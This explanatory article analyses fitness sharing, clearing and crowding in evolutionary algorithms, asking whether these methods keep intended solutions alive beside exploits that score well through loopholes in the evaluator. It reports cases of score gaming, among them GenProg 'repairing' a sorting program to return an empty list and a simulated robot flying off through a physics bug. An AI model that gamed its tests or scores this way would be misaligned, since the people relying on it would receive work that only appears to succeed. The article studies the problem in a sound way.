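# Fitness sharing, crowding and speciation: whether protecting niches keeps intended and exploiting solutions alive together

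## Evolutionary search, loopholes in the score, and takeover by one lineage

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search method modelled on animal breeding. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them over many rounds by copying the better ones with small random changes. Engineers use such algorithms for problems where nobody can write the solution down directly but a program can grade an attempt, such as designing the gait of a legged robot, the lenses of a telescope or a patch for faulty software. The basic algorithm tends to end with a population of near-identical candidates. Researchers devised niching methods, which keep several kinds of candidate in the population at once, mainly to help the search explore. These methods also matter when the grading has a loophole, because otherwise one kind of candidate that scores well without doing the job may take over the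 population.

### The loop and the score

Each round of evolutionary search is called a generation. An evaluator gives every candidate a score, also called its fitness. The algorithm selects parents, favouring high scores, and copies them. It then varies the copies by changing them at random (mutation) or by combining parts of two parents (crossover), and the evaluator scores the results. A lineage is a candidate together with its ancestors and descendants.

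Each candidate has a genotype and a behaviour. Its genotype is what the algorithm copies and alters, such as a string of bits, the weights of a neural network or the source code of a program. Its behaviour, which biologists would call its phenotype, is what it does when it runs. Many genotypes can share one behaviour. For example, two programs can differ by a line that doesn't affect their output. Mutation changes the genotype, while the evaluator usually measures behaviour.

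The score is a stand-in for what the designer wants. Someone who wants a robot to walk might score it by the distance it covers before it falls. A high score usually goes with the intended behavior, but selection acts only on the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts of cases where the two diverged. One describes how Karl Sims, in the early 1990s, scored evolving virtual creatures by their average ground speed and got tall, rigid bodies that toppled over.

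### GenProg and the empty list

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) describes GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution. GenProg started with a faulty program, a few tests that the program already passed, and one test that exposed the bug. It kept 40 variants of the program. A variant earned one point for each ordinary test it passed and ten for the bug-exposing test, and GenProg discarded any variant with no points, including the third or so that failed to compile. It chose parents with probability proportional to score, spliced them, and mutated the results by deleting, inserting or swapping statements. The run ended when a variant passed every test. GenProg repaired ten C programs, totaling 63,000 lines, and took a little over three minutes on average to find a repair.

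MIT Lincoln Laboratory then tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order, but not that it contained the input numbers. According to Weimer's keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013), the "repaired" program always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no two items in the wrong order. With more tests, GenProg produced a better repair.

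An exploit is a candidate like this one, which scores well through a loophole in the evaluator without doing the intended task. An honest solution gets its score by doing the task. Neither term implies a motive, since GenProg shuffled statements at random and kept what passed.

The exploit was easy to reach because deletion was one of GenProg's three kinds of edit. A few deletions are probably enough to make almost any program print nothing, whereas a real repair needs the right statement in the right place. Lehman and colleagues regard this as typical, since a loophole is often easier to reach than the outcome the experimenter intended. The 2009 experiments had already produced a milder version. Weimer and colleagues ran GenProg on a web server with a security hole but withheld the test for POST requests (the kind a browser sends when it submits a form), and GenProg closed the hole by disabling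 POST requests altogether.

Better tests remove particular loopholes but not the gap between score and goal. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's creators Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note that tests are partial by nature, so one can always construct a program that satisfies them and is still wrong. The problem has not faded as the methods have grown more powerful. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26 accounts of surprising results from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented and many of them exploits, and concluded that such behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI".

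GenProg stops at the first variant with a perfect score, so its exploit only had to appear before a correct repair did. Most evolutionary searches continue after finding a good candidate, so an exploit in them also reproduces.

### Takeover in a population of 100

Suppose a population holds 99 honest solutions that each score 1 and one exploit that scores 10. The algorithm picks parents in proportion to score, as GenProg did. To isolate the effect of selection, we assume that copying is perfect, so each child is the same type as its parent, and that the two scores stay fixed.

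The scores add up to 99 + 10 = 109, and the exploit accounts for 10 of that. On average, then, 10/109 of the next generation descends from it, a little over 9%. The same sum applies again to the new mixture. If p is the exploit's share in one generation, its expected share in the next is

10p / (10p + (1 − p)).

The ratio of exploits to honest solutions grows tenfold each time: 1 to 99, then 10 to 99, 100 to 99, and 1,000 to 99.

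| Generation | Exploits to honest solutions | Exploit's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 : 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 : 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 : 99 | 91% |
| 4 | 10,000 : 99 | 99% |

After four generations about one honest solution remains, and after a fifth the expected number is a tenth of one. Takeover is this spread of one lineage until it fills the population. The table uses the average result for each generation. Real runs vary, but chance is unlikely to prevent takeover. If the algorithm draws the hundred parents independently, the probability that the lone exploit leaves no offspring in the first generation is about 1 in 15,000.

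An exploit can take over with much less than a tenfold advantage in score. If it scores s times as much as an honest solution, the ratio of exploits to honest solutions after t generations is sᵗ to 99. At double the score, the exploit reaches half the population in about seven generations, and at a 10% advantage in about 48. A single exploit that is only 10% better has roughly a four-in-five probability of dying out by chance before it spreads. But in a long run the same exploit can arise many times, and only one of those copies has to spread for it to take over.

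Other selection rules can be harsher about small margins. One widely studied algorithm, the (μ+1) evolutionary algorithm, where μ (the Greek letter mu) is the population size, produces one new candidate at a time:

1. Pick a parent at random, ignoring scores.
2. Copy it with mutation.
3. Pick the worst-scoring member of the population, choosing at random among ties.
4. If the new candidate scores at least as well as that member, put it in that member's place.

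Under this scheme, the honest lineage can never gain a place among the hundred candidates above, even though every member has the same chance to be a parent. Honest solutions have the worst score, so every new solution, honest or exploiting, replaces an honest one. The exploit fills the population after about 520 offspring on average, or a little over five generations' worth, whether it scores 10 or 1.01.

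### TwoMax: losing a peak without any disadvantage

In that example the exploit has the higher score, so perhaps its victory is no surprise. The theory of evolutionary algorithms has a test function that removes the advantage. In TwoMax, candidates are strings of n bits, and the score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger:

TwoMax(x) = max(ones in x, zeros in x).

On TwoMax, a random string of n bits scores a little over n/2, and the score rises from there along two slopes, towards the string of all ones and the string of all zeros. These two peaks both score n and differ in every bit. Finding one is easy, but finding both requires keeping candidates on each slope long enough to reach its peak. This makes TwoMax a standard test for methods that preserve variety.

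Without such a method, the (μ+1) algorithm almost always fails to find both peaks when its population is small. Sudholt (2018), in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*, a survey of proved results, states that if μ grows more slowly than n/log n, the probability of finding both peaks within n^(n−1) steps tends to zero as n grows, and the expected time to find both is at least of order n^n. At n = 30, n^n is about 2 × 10⁴⁴. For comparison, *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022), which tabulates the known results on TwoMax, uses a time of order μ·n·log n as its standard for success.

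The outcome depends on whether copies of the first peak found fill the population before the search reaches the other peak. Suppose the all-zeros string appears first. Each time the algorithm picks it as a parent, there is a bit more than a one-in-three chance that no bits flip, which adds another top-scoring copy and removes one of the worst candidates. Even a candidate one bit short of the other peak must flip only that bit, which is n − 1 times less likely than copying a parent perfectly. A rough count gives the condition in the theorem. The copies need on the order of μ·log μ steps to fill the population, and each step has at most a 1/n chance of reaching the other peak. The chance of reaching it in time is therefore around μ·log μ/n, which vanishes when μ is small compared with n/log n. Once the copies fill the population, the only way to reach the other peak is to flip all n bits at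 once.

The theorem covers only small populations, and a very large one has time to finish both climbs. Many practical searches do use small populations, such as GenProg's 40 variants, because each evaluation takes a lot of computation.

TwoMax shows that a lineage of intended solutions can die out because it climbs more slowly than an exploiting lineage, even when both can reach the same top score. In the Lincoln Laboratory suite, a program that sorts correctly and a program that returns an empty list both pass every test, so their scores tie like the two peaks of TwoMax. Either lineage could reach the top first and drive out the other, but if loopholes are usually easier to reach than real solutions, the exploiting lineage is more likely to win.

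### Why banning duplicates is not enough

Sudholt reports that banning duplicate genotypes also fails, even though it stops copies of the all-zeros string from filling the population. With the ban in place and μ small compared with √n, the probability of finding both peaks within n^(n−2) steps still tends to zero.

The population now fills with near-copies. The all-zeros string has n neighbours that differ from it in one bit. They are all distinct genotypes and all score n − 1, which is at least as good as anything on the other slope that has not yet reached its peak. The same lineage still takes over, but more slowly, because the neighbours descend mainly from a single all-zeros string and no longer from a growing crowd of copies. The theorem therefore requires a smaller population.

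The ban would be even weaker for programs. Renaming a variable in an empty-list exploit, or adding a statement that never runs, produces a new genotype. Weimer and colleagues found that GenProg's successful variants usually carried irrelevant edits like these, so they added a clean-up stage to remove them. In a population of 40 textually different programs, all 40 could easily be using the same exploit of returning nothing.

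Banning duplicate scores does no better. Under that rule, a new candidate replaces any existing one with the same score. Sudholt gives an exponentially long expected time for finding both peaks, even with much larger populations. Once a candidate reaches one peak, its descendants spread back down that slope and displace candidates of equal score on the other. More basically, the two peaks have the same score, so this rule could never keep both in the population. In the sorting example, it would allow only one program with full marks, whether that program sorted correctly or exploited a loophole.

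Both bans fail because they use the wrong definition of similarity. To keep candidates on both slopes of TwoMax, an algorithm has to treat strings of nearly all zeros as one kind and strings of nearly all ones as another. Niching methods group similar candidates into niches and make the members of each niche compete mainly with one another. They do this by dividing the score among the members, having offspring replace the candidates they resemble, or giving each niche its own quota of offspring.

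Whether that is enough to keep an intended lineage alive beside an exploit with ten times its score, and for how long, depends on the arithmetic and on where the algorithm draws the boundaries between niches. Whether its survival helps the designer is a separate question, because takeover by an exploit can look like success. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a note from a university lab, describes a student who evolved virtual soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm, as a first step before trying a population split into islands. The best score rose and then levelled off, as expected. The student's supervisor, who knew the problem was tricky, asked for a video, which showed a robot flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation. If a robot that walked as intended had survived in the same population, somebody might have compared the two and asked why one scored so much better.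 But the best-score curve might have looked the same, and then nobody would have compared them.

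## Fitness sharing and clearing: dividing the score among similar candidates

Fitness sharing divides a candidate's score by the number of similar candidates in the population. The evaluator's scores don't change, but selection uses the divided scores, so a lineage loses part of its advantage as it spreads. The idea comes from ecology, where a meadow can feed only a limited number of animals and a newcomer may eat better on poorer ground that no others are grazing. Shir, in a doctoral thesis on niching, traces the idea to John Holland's work of 1975 and the working method to Goldberg and Richardson in 1987.

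### The formula

The algorithm measures the distance d between every two candidates, by whatever rule the designer chooses. A sharing function then turns each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

sh(d) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d is less than σ, and 0 otherwise.

Here σ (sigma) is the sharing radius, the distance beyond which two candidates no longer share their scores. The exponent α (alpha) sets how similarity falls with distance. Designers nearly always set it to 1, so similarity falls linearly from 1 for identical candidates to 0 at the radius. A candidate's niche count m is the sum of its similarities to every member of the population, including itself. Its shared score is its ordinary score f divided by m.

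Suppose two identical candidates and a third, half a radius away from them, all score 10. Each twin has a niche count of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 and a shared score of 4. The third has a niche count of 2 and a shared score of 5. A fourth candidate scores only 5 but lies more than a radius from the others, so it keeps its full score, which ties with the third and beats both twins.

Fitness sharing compares every pair of candidates in each generation, which means 4,950 comparisons for a population of 100. *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) lists this as a drawback, but notes that it adds little when evaluating candidates takes most of the computing time.

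### Where the two lineages settle

This example again uses a population of 99 honest solutions that score 1 and one exploit that scores 10, with perfect copying. It assumes that the two lineages lie more than a radius apart and that the measured distance between members of the same lineage is zero. The figures for this pair, here and below, are calculated from the formula, not measured in a run.

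If there are E exploits, each has a shared score of 10/E, so together they have 10. If there are H honest solutions, each has 1/H, so together they have 1. Selection in proportion to shared score therefore gives the exploits 10/11 of the next generation on average and the honest solutions 1/11, whatever their numbers were before, as long as each lineage has at least one member. Out of 100 places, the honest lineage gets about 9.

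The same cancellation works for any number of separate peaks, and each peak gets places in proportion to its height. Gan and Warwick, in *A Variable Radius Niching Technique for Speciation in Genetic Algorithms*, describe the effect as lowering the occupied peaks until candidates on all of them have the same score. With 91 exploits and 9 honest solutions, the shared scores are 10/91 and 1/9, both about 0.11.

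With sharing, the exploit reaches 91% of the population in one generation instead of three, because the single exploiting solution keeps its full score of 10 while each of the 99 honest solutions keeps 1/99 of a point. The exploit then stops spreading, whereas without sharing it continues. Horn and Goldberg showed analytically in *A timing analysis of convergence to fitness sharing equilibrium* that selection with sharing reaches its equilibrium as fast as selection alone reaches a uniform population.

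All this assumes that the niches don't overlap. If each honest solution has a similarity s to each exploit, the exploits add to its niche count. A single honest solution among a large number N of exploits then has a niche count of about Ns and a shared score of about 1/(Ns), while each exploit has about 10/N, so the honest lineage grows only if s is below 0.1. Deb and Goldberg published the general condition in 1989, which is that the similarity must be smaller than the lower peak's height divided by the higher one's. *Supplemental information for Ecological Theory Provides Insights into Evolutionary Computation* shows that this condition is equivalent to ecologists' rule for when two species can coexist.

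With α = 1, a similarity below 0.1 means a distance of more than nine tenths of the radius. Even below that limit, the honest share shrinks as similarity rises, from about 5 places in 100 at a similarity of 0.05 to 1 at 0.09. In *The Nature of Niching*, Horn (1997) studied the two-niche case in detail and found the same gradual decline as overlap and score differences grow, though the equilibrium held up well even under severe selection.

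### Losing the honest lineage by chance

Honest solutions get nine places in 100 only on average. Roulette-wheel selection, the usual form of proportional selection, draws each parent independently, with probability proportional to its shared score. Each draw picks an honest solution with probability p = 1/11, so all N draws miss the honest lineage with probability (1 − p)^N.

The honest niche has a total shared score of 1 whether it holds 14 solutions or 4, so its chance of surviving into the next generation is the same. The honest lineage would therefore be lost in a single unlucky generation rather than by gradual decline.

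For N = 100, that probability is about 0.00007 per generation, which adds up to a 7% chance of loss over 1,000 generations. For N = 50, it is 0.0085, so the lineage lasts 117 generations on average and has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of surviving 1,000 generations. With 40 candidates, the size of GenProg's population, the lineage lasts about 45 generations on average.

The calculation also runs backwards. To keep the honest lineage for t generations with probability γ (gamma), the designer needs (1 − (1 − p)^N)^t to be at least γ. Solving for N gives

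N ≥ ln(1 − γ^(1/t)) / ln(1 − p).

For a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 generations when p = 1/11, N must be at least 104. For 10,000 generations, the minimum rises only to 128. The required N depends far more on the score ratio than on the length of the run.

| Exploit's score, as a multiple of the honest score | Honest places in 100, on average | Population for 95% survival over 1,000 generations |
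|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 15 |
| 2 | 33 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 104 |
| 100 | 1 | 993 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9,883 |

For large ratios the population has to be about ten times the ratio.

Mahfoud's thesis, *Niching methods for genetic algorithms* (1995), derives lower bounds of this kind on the population needed to keep a fixed number of niches with probability γ, for both equal and unequal niches. It also relates population size to the expected time before a niche disappears. The figure of 104 is for an easier case than his, because only one of the two niches is in any real danger. If the designer wants ten equal niches all to survive the same 1,000 generations, each has p = 1/10, and the chance of losing at least one is at most ten times the chance of losing a particular one, which gives a population of 116. Protecting one honest lineage beside an exploit that scores ten times as much therefore takes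 nearly as large a population as protecting ten equal niches.

Designers rarely know enough to use such a bound. Della Cioppa, Marcelli and Napoli (2011), in *Speciation in Evolutionary Algorithms*, point out that Mahfoud's method requires estimates of the number and heights of the niches, which real problems seldom supply. Exploits make this worse, because nobody can estimate the height of a peak created by an undiscovered bug.

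Perfect copying is also an optimistic assumption, since about a third of GenProg's variants failed to compile. If a third of the honest solutions' offspring break in the same way, p falls from 1/11 to about 0.06, and the chance of losing the lineage from a population of 100 over 1,000 generations rises from 7% to about 85%. The population needed for a 95% chance of survival rises from 104 to 158.

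Two changes to the algorithm reduce the risk. One is stochastic universal selection, which spins the wheel once and picks parents at N evenly spaced pointers. An honest niche whose members sit side by side on the wheel and span 9.09 pointer-widths then gets nine or ten parents every time. Sareni and Krähenbühl compared it with two other selection schemes under sharing, on two functions with five peaks each. Stochastic universal selection did best with both 100 candidates and 30, whereas the other two lost peaks in the short runs. The lowest peak in those tests was a quarter as high as the highest, a much smaller gap than tenfold.

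The other change is elitism, which copies the best candidate of each niche into the next generation. Della Cioppa and colleagues do this in their algorithm and note that it lowers the population needed to maintain a given number of species. Elitism also prevents the honest lineage from being lost to an unlucky draw, provided the algorithm recognises that lineage as a separate niche.

### Scaling the scores

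Sharing spreads the population over the slopes of each peak, and the usual correction for this favours the exploit. A candidate partway up a peak, with 80% of the top score and a niche count 20% lower, has the same shared score as a candidate at the summit. Designers often correct this by raising the score to a power before dividing it, which sharpens the peaks. With squared scores, the 80% becomes 64%, and the candidate at the summit has a clearly higher shared score.

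Squaring also turns a tenfold gap into a hundredfold one. The exploits' niche is then worth 100 and the honest niche 1, so each selection has a 1 in 101 chance of picking the honest lineage. In a population of 100, roulette-wheel selection has a 37% chance of missing that lineage entirely in each generation, so it lasts fewer than three generations on average.

Sareni and Krähenbühl warn that too high a power lets "super-individuals" dominate, and the population converges too early. *A dilemma for fitness sharing with a scaling function* (1995) explains why sharing with scaling needs a larger population. Both papers recommend annealing the power, which means changing it gradually during the run. This helps the search settle on summits without losing peaks early on, but if the power ends at 2, the honest lineage faces the same 37% from that point. A power below 1 has the opposite effect. Taking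 square roots gives the honest lineage about 24 places in 100, but weakens the pull towards the top of every peak.

### When the worst candidate is the one to go

With sharing, the (μ+1) algorithm removes the candidate with the lowest shared score after each new offspring. It does not use a roulette wheel to pick survivors.

Suppose one honest solution is left among μ − 1 exploits, and an exploit has just produced another. The honest solution is alone in its niche and keeps its full score of 1, while the μ exploits get r/μ each, where r is the ratio of an exploit's score to an honest solution's. The honest solution survives only if r/μ is below 1, so μ must exceed r. Against a tenfold exploit, 11 candidates are enough, and its survival doesn't depend on chance. Any overlap between the niches raises the number of candidates needed, to 20 at a similarity of 0.05.

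The weakness is that r may have no upper limit. A population of 100 keeps the honest lineage when r is 99 but loses it when r is 101. A simulated robot that flies off through a bug in the physics may cover a thousand times the distance of one that walks, and a later mutation may double that. If the exploit's score keeps growing this way, r eventually exceeds any fixed population size.

One defence is to cap the score. Test suites already have a cap, since a program can't do better than passing every test. The Lincoln Laboratory exploit and a correct sorting program both get full marks, so sharing gives each lineage half the places as long as the algorithm puts them in different niches. For an open-ended score such as distance, the designer has to choose the cap. If the cap is twice the intended solution's score and the exploit reaches it, the intended lineage gets a third of the places. But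 the designer then needs to know roughly what a good intended solution would score, and a cap set too low stops selection from improving intended solutions.

Another option is to score candidates by rank. *Fitness Scaling Options for Genetic Algorithm* describes the default in MathWorks' software, which gives the candidate in position k of the sorted list a score proportional to 1/√k and so "removes the effect of the spread of the raw scores". If the algorithm ranks the candidates before dividing by the niche count, the honest lineage settles at about 33 places in 100, whether the exploit scores 10 or 10 million.

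The order of the two steps matters because dividing before ranking lets the ratio between raw scores affect the ranking. At a ratio of 1,000, a single honest solution among 99 exploits has a shared score of 1, while each exploit has about 10, so the honest solution ranks last and probably leaves no offspring.

### What the TwoMax theorems add

The arithmetic so far assumes two established lineages that are copied perfectly. TwoMax, which has one peak at all zeros and another at all ones, tests whether sharing can get a population to both peaks in the first place. *On the Benefits and Risks of Using Fitness Sharing for Multimodal Optimisation* (Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges, 2019) analyses fitness sharing on TwoMax with a sharing radius of n/2, measuring distance as the difference in the number of ones.

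With μ = 2, the probability that sharing fails and both members end on the same peak exceeds one half by a constant margin. From there, the expected time to find the other peak is at least of order n^(n/2). About half the time both starting strings lie on the same slope, and the algorithm then rejects every offspring that moves back down it. At n = 100, two copies of the all-zeros string and one offspring with a single 1-bit have shared scores of 33.56, 33.56 and 33.45, so the algorithm removes the offspring.

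The algorithm can also fail when the two strings start on opposite slopes. Both are near the middle at first, so they overlap almost completely, and sharing barely protects the weaker one. The weaker string is sure to survive if the stronger is at most one and a half times as far from the midpoint as it is. If the ratio is larger, the weaker string can be eliminated as soon as the algorithm copies the stronger one. Two independent hill-climbers would do better, since they find different peaks with probability one half.

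With μ of 3 or more, sharing always finds both peaks, in an expected time of order μ·n·log n. The whole population may still climb one slope first, but once it contains two copies of the all-zeros string, they lower the shared scores of nearby strings enough that moving away raises a string's shared score. For example, if n = 100 and the population holds two such copies and a third string with 10 ones, that third string may produce an offspring with 11. The offspring has a lower raw score than its parent (89 against 90) but a higher shared score (25.141 against 25.140), so the parent is removed. Repeated replacements like this move the outermost string down the slope, past the middle and up the other side.

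Sharing can therefore recover a peak that the population never reached or has lost. But this depends on features of TwoMax that a real problem may lack. Its scores all lie between n/2 and n, so no string scores more than twice another, and an unbroken path of single-bit changes connects the peaks. A program that returns an empty list, for example, probably has no such path to one that sorts.

### Too many offspring at once

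Producing several offspring before removing any candidates can undo the protection. In the (2+2) variant, two parents produce two offspring, and the algorithm keeps the best two of the four. Oliveto and colleagues proved that the probability of both members of the population ending on the same peak tends to 1 as n grows.

This happens because the algorithm computes the shared scores once and then makes all its removals. Suppose there is one string on each slope, the left one slightly fitter, and each produces an exact copy. Both strings on the left now have a higher shared score than both strings on the right. The algorithm keeps the top two, which leaves the right slope empty. A step like this has a constant probability in each generation, and the climb takes many generations, so it almost certainly happens before either string reaches its peak.

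In their experiments at n = 100, with 1,000 runs for each setting, 12 parents always found both peaks with up to 5 offspring but never with 12. Across all settings, runs always succeeded when there were fewer offspring than half the number of parents (rounded down), and almost always failed when there were at least as many offspring as parents.

The honest lineage has the same problem. Suppose a population at the equilibrium of 91 exploits and 9 honest solutions copies each candidate once and keeps the best 100 of the 200. Copying produces 182 exploits with a shared score of 0.0549 each and 18 honest solutions with 0.0556 each, so all 18 honest solutions survive, along with 82 exploits. The next round of copying produces 164 exploits with 0.061 each and 36 honest solutions with 0.028 each. The best 100 are now all exploits, so the honest lineage disappears one generation after doubling from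 9 to 18. Recomputing the shared scores after every removal would prevent this and bring the numbers back to about 91 and 9.

Sharing can also score whole populations instead of individual candidates. *Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration*, by Friedrich, Oliveto and colleagues, compared several diversity methods on TwoMax, a function with two peaks. Its version of sharing, as Sudholt describes it, adds up the shared scores in each possible set of survivors and keeps the set with the highest total. This finds both peaks with μ as small as 2, in the same order of time, because the best set always includes the strings with the fewest and the most ones.

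It also solves the problem of the unbounded score. Any set of survivors with both lineages has a total of 10 + 1 = 11, and any set without honest solutions has 10. If the exploit scored a million, the totals would be 1,000,001 and 1,000,000, so the last honest solution would still survive. The obstacle is the amount of computation. With 100 parents and one offspring there are 101 sets to compare, but with 100 offspring there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸.

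### Clearing

Clearing, which Pétrowski introduced in 1996, gives a niche's resources only to its best members. It has a radius σ like sharing and a niche capacity κ (kappa), the number of members that may keep their scores. In each generation the algorithm does the following:

1. Sort the candidates by score.
2. Take the best one and make it a winner, which keeps its full score.
3. Go down the list through the candidates within σ of that winner. Let the next κ − 1 of them keep their scores too, and set the rest to zero.
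4. Repeat from the best remaining candidate that still has a score and hasn't yet had its turn.

In the (μ+1) algorithm, clearing protects the honest lineage at any score ratio if μ is at least 2κ. Two niches can have at most 2κ winners between them, so at least one of the μ + 1 candidates always has a score of zero, and such a candidate is removed before any honest winner. The honest lineage is therefore as safe from an exploit that scores 10 million as from one that scores 1.01.

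The capacity also determines how many places the honest lineage is sure to keep. With 100 places and κ = 50, exploits fill 50 and the honest lineage keeps the other 50. With κ = 1, each lineage is sure of only one place, and the other 98 candidates have a score of zero. A capacity as large as the population makes the method an ordinary evolutionary algorithm.

Proportional selection removes this protection. If κ = 1, it chooses between one honest winner with a score of 1 and one exploit with a score of 10, so the honest lineage again gets 1/11 of the draws and has the same 7% chance of dying out over 1,000 generations. Shir notes that clearing never fixes the peak candidates in place under proportional selection.

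A larger capacity makes things worse. With κ = 10 and 100 places, the exploits' ten winners score 100 in total. The honest lineage averages nine members, too few to fill its ten places, so any shortfall carries over to the next generation. Its expected size halves in about 11 generations and falls to one in about 90. Keeping the best member of each niche by elitism, which Sareni and Krähenbühl mention as a natural companion to clearing, fixes this.

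In *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism*, Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018) proved that clearing with a radius of n/2 finds both peaks of TwoMax in an expected time of order μ·n·log n if the population size μ is at least κn²/4. For strings of 100 bits and κ = 1, that means 2,500 candidates, whereas sharing needs 3. Smaller populations may also work, but they showed that populations much smaller than n are too small to escape a peak.

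The population is large so that losing candidates can drift away from the peak. They all score zero and tie for worst, so selection favors no direction of mutation among them and they move at random. Meanwhile the winner keeps producing offspring close to itself, and these replace some of the drifting candidates. Drift outpaces this replacement only when winners are a tiny fraction of the population. A candidate can then get past the radius, where it founds a new niche and can start climbing.

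Clearing does not depend on the exact scores. Sudholt notes that it also works on versions of TwoMax with different slopes, while the analysis of sharing is sensitive to absolute fitness values. The proof for clearing also covers distances between the bit strings themselves, whereas the proofs for sharing measure distance only by the number of ones.

Clearing still needs a population large enough to hold a winner from every niche. When winners fill the population, a new niche with a better score pushes out the worst winner, which would be the honest solution if the others were different exploits. Clearing is also harsher than sharing when the radius is so wide that an honest solution falls in an exploit's niche. Sharing leaves the honest solution with a tenth of an exploit's shared score, while clearing with κ = 1 gives it zero, the same score GenProg gives a program that doesn't compile.

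## Crowding: making offspring replace the candidates they resemble

Crowding restricts which member of the population an offspring may replace, without changing the scores that selection acts on, as sharing and clearing do. If an exploit's offspring can replace only other exploits, its descendants cannot displace intended solutions, however high they score. The method therefore depends on finding the right candidate to replace, which the early versions often failed to do.

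### De Jong's crowding and its replacement errors

Cedeño and Vemuri's *Analysis of Speciation and Niching in the Multi-Niche Crowding GA* traces the idea to Cavicchio's 1970 "preselection", in which an offspring could replace a parent only by scoring higher. Kenneth De Jong generalised it in 1975. For each offspring, his algorithm draws a small random sample of the population and has the offspring replace the most similar member of the sample. The sample size is called the crowding factor.

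This step doesn't compare scores, so an offspring that fails to compile can replace a program that sorts correctly. The sample may also contain no candidate from the offspring's peak. If 100 candidates are spread evenly over five peaks and the crowding factor is 3, this happens with probability 0.8³, or 51%. The offspring then replaces a candidate from another peak, which is called a replacement error. *Seeking Multiple Solutions*, a survey of niching methods by Li, Epitropakis and colleagues (2016), reports Mahfoud's finding that these errors prevented De Jong's method from keeping more than two of five peaks.

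With only two lineages that lie far apart, the errors do less harm. In a population of 91 exploits and 9 honest solutions, with a sample of three, an exploit's offspring replaces an honest solution only if all three sampled candidates are honest, which happens less than once in 1,000 times. An honest offspring replaces an exploit whenever the sample contains no honest solution, which happens about three times in four. So the errors help the smaller lineage recover. If the algorithm draws parents in proportion to score and copies them perfectly, the honest lineage settles at about 24 places in 100 against an exploit with ten times its score, and at about 1 in 100 against one with 10,000 times its score. These figures, like the others below for honest and exploiting lineages, are calculated from the rules, not measured in runs.

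### Deterministic crowding

Mahfoud built a model of crowding to find out why it had worked so badly for two decades, and redesigned it as deterministic crowding. In each generation the algorithm does the following:

1. Divide the population at random into pairs of parents.
2. Cross each pair and mutate the results, which gives two children.
3. Match each child with one of the two parents. There are two ways of doing this, and the algorithm uses the one with the smaller total distance between children and parents.
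4. Put each child in the place of its matched parent if the child scores no worse. Otherwise keep the parent.

Suppose child A is at distance 2 from parent 1 and 9 from parent 2, while child B is at distance 6 from parent 1 and 5 from parent 2. Matching A with parent 1 and B with parent 2 gives a total distance of 7, and the opposite matching gives 15, so A competes with parent 1 and B with parent 2.

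The method no longer draws a random sample, so it needs no crowding factor. Li and colleagues count it as a merit that the method also needs no niche radius or estimate of the number of peaks. This is useful when one peak comes from an undiscovered bug, because a designer can hardly say in advance how far that peak lies from the intended one.

Descriptions of the method differ on ties. The version in the survey replaces a parent only if the child scores strictly higher, while the version in the runtime analyses discussed below also accepts a child with an equal score. The difference matters when the score has a maximum. In the Lincoln Laboratory example, a correct sorting program passes every test, and so does a mutant of it that returns an empty list. If equal children can replace their parents, the mutant can take the correct program's place. Under the strict rule, the correct program keeps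 its place for the rest of the run. But the strict rule also stops lineages from drifting among variants with equal scores, which is often how a search gets off a plateau.

### Why the exploit's height drops out

In the earlier example, 99 honest solutions score 1 and one exploit scores 10. Leaving crossover aside for now, each child has one parent and competes only with that parent, so the exploit's child can replace only the exploit. With perfect copying, the population still has 99 honest solutions and one exploit after a million generations, even if the exploit scores 10 million.

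The honest lineage also loses places through mutation. Eventually an honest parent has a child that exploits the loophole, and the child replaces its parent because it scores higher. This is almost impossible to reverse, because an honest child of an exploit scores lower than its parent and the algorithm rejects it. An exploit that scores 1.01 does as much damage this way as one that scores 10 million, because the damage depends on how easily each lineage reaches the loophole.

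Suppose 100 honest lineages evolve independently, and each finds the loophole with probability 0.001 per generation. A given lineage is still honest after t generations with probability 0.999ᵗ. The expected number of honest lineages is about 90 after 100 generations, 37 after 1,000, and 0.67 after 5,000. The probability that at least one is still honest after 5,000 generations is 1 − (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰, or 49%.

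A larger population helps little. With 200 lineages, the probability that at least one has not converted by generation 5,000 rises from 49% to 74%, but the average time until the last one converts rises only from about 5,200 generations to about 5,900. Making the loophole half as easy to reach doubles that average.

Real lineages won't all be equally close to the loophole, and this spread matters more than population size. If 50 lineages find the loophole with probability 0.0019 per generation and the other 50 with probability 0.0001, the average stays at 0.001, but about 30 of the 100 are still honest after 5,000 generations, nearly all of them from the second group. A population that starts with varied designs may therefore keep honest solutions much longer than one that starts from copies of a single program. GenProg is an unfavourable case because it starts from a single program and its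 loophole is only a few deletions away.

### The TwoMax theorem

The independence of lineages gives a simple theorem on TwoMax, whose two peaks are the all-zeros and all-ones strings. Sudholt states it for the (μ+1) algorithm with mutation only, changed so that each offspring competes with its own parent instead of the worst member of the population. If μ is at most polynomial in the string length n, every member of the population reaches a peak in an expected time of order μ·n·log n, and the population then contains both peaks with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−μ).

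Each of the μ lineages behaves like a separate hill-climber. The two slopes are mirror images, so each lineage is equally likely to end on either peak. All μ lineages end on the same peak with probability 2^(−(μ−1)); otherwise the population reaches both peaks. The probability of reaching both is about 0.998 with ten lineages and 0.9999999981 with thirty.

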